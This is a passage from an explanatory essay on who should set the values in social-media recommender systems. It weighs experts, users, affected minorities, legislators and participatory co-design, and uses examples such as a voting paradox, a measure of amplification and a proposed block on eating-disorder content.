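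**Experts** have the best claim to decide when a decision depends on consequences that most people cannot see. A psychiatrist knows more than a typical user about how dieting videos affect somebody with an eating disorder, and an engineer can predict how a new ranking weight will affect the rest of the feed. Somebody also has to choose the default settings, since few users change them. But knowing the consequences doesn't give experts authority over values. A psychiatrist can estimate how much harm the videos do, but has no special right to decide how much freedom a patient should give up to avoid it.

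Users have to live with the feed, and their needs differ. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research on misinformation in which some people wanted to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others wanted to see what their relatives were reading so that they could talk to them about it. No single weight for accuracy would suit both groups, but if users set their own weights, each group can have what it wants.

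That works only when the choice mainly affects the person making it. If a man asks for more posts that mock a local teacher, much of the harm falls on her. Personal weights may also narrow what people see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level in the population, so that nobody can completely mute opposing values.

For decisions that everyone has to share, users could vote, but a vote may not produce a ranking. Suppose a third of users hold each of these views:

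| Group | Most important | Second | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy | Safety | Entertainment |
| B | Safety | Entertainment | Accuracy |
| C | Entertainment | Accuracy | Safety |

Two-thirds of users (groups A and C) put accuracy above safety, two-thirds (A and B) put safety above entertainment, and two-thirds (B and C) put entertainment above accuracy, so majority voting cannot rank the three values. The platform could average people's ratings instead, but then users would gain influence by exaggerating. Stray and colleagues discuss such methods under social choice, the study of how to combine people's preferences, and conclude that designers who use them still have to make moral choices. Someone has to decide what people vote on, who may vote and which rights are not up for a vote.

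**Affected groups** may need protection from a majority of users. The majority can always outvote a small minority on how much abuse to tolerate, even though the minority receives most of it. Members of the minority may also know from experience where a rule fails, which helps in writing a better one. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from minority users that platforms removed their posts as hate speech when they had quoted abuse to object to it. It is hard to find someone to speak for a group, because its members disagree with each other and the most organised may not be typical.

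**Legislators** can claim a mandate that no company or panel has, because voters can remove them. They can also bind every large platform at once. A video app that turns off autoplay alone may lose users to its rivals, but a law covering them all would remove much of that risk. However, a government that can set a feed's priorities can also use that power to promote its own views. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that governments or platforms could use their method to force values on a population.

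Laws also need terms that engineers can apply, and Stray and colleagues argue that many proposals lack them. One proposed target is amplification, commonly defined as a type of content's share of people's feeds divided by its share of everything available. If extremist posts make up 5 per cent of all posts and 10 per cent of feeds, their amplification is 2. If extremists then post so much that their posts make up 10 per cent of the total and 12 per cent of feeds, amplification falls to 1.2, although people see more extremist posts than before.

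### The argument for co-design

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers share the decision with users, creators and others the system affects. The proposal comes from participatory design, which began in Scandinavia as a way for trade unions and workers to influence the technology in their workplaces.

The paper distinguishes four levels of participation. In consultation, designers ask people for their opinions. In involvement, people contribute more substantially to decisions. In participation, they guide the design and may set the agenda, and in co-production they have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes. By this standard, most user research is only consultation, as when a company runs a focus group but keeps the power to choose the weights.

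Under full co-production, the participants would help decide whether a recommender is needed at all, what data it uses, how to measure success and whether the system is good enough to launch. In a music service, for example, listeners may want to know when their favourite artists release something, artists may want their new songs to compete with their old hits, and the company needs to make a profit. Ekstrand and colleagues want all of them to work out the design together, with designers contributing their expertise but not having the final say.

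The best argument for this is that most values have no agreed meaning until someone applies them. Designers who define social good on their own and then test whether they have achieved it can succeed by their own standard and still miss what people needed. Ekstrand and colleagues also hypothesize that people will trust a system more if their community had a say in it.

They acknowledge several difficulties. They expect the method to start with small systems, because nobody knows how to represent a global platform's users in a group of manageable size. Even experienced designers find metrics hard to interpret. Participants can judge from their own recommendations whether a feed seems varied, but not whether it treats thousands of creators fairly. The company may also keep control of the data and the computers, which would give it more power than the participants.

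Co-design doesn't remove conflicts between values either. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that participants who disagree could arrange their goals in a hierarchy, provided they draw it up themselves. But if artists rank exposure first and listeners rank relevance first, the group still needs a rule for deciding between them. Most of the paper's proposals are untested. Its case is stronger for a library, an archive or an artists' collective, where the people affected can meet, than for a platform with a billion users.

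On a large platform, dividing the decisions among several groups would make more sense than giving them all to one. Legislators could set minimum standards that no weight can override. The people most exposed to a harm could help define it, experts could measure it and estimate what each option would do, and users could set their own weights within those limits. For the dieting videos, a law might require platforms to offer a way to block harmful topics. People who have recovered from eating disorders could help decide what the block covers and how slowly it lifts, clinicians could test whether it helps, and each user would choose whether to turn it on. Somebody would still have to decide what the app does for a user who is ill and doesn't know about the setting.
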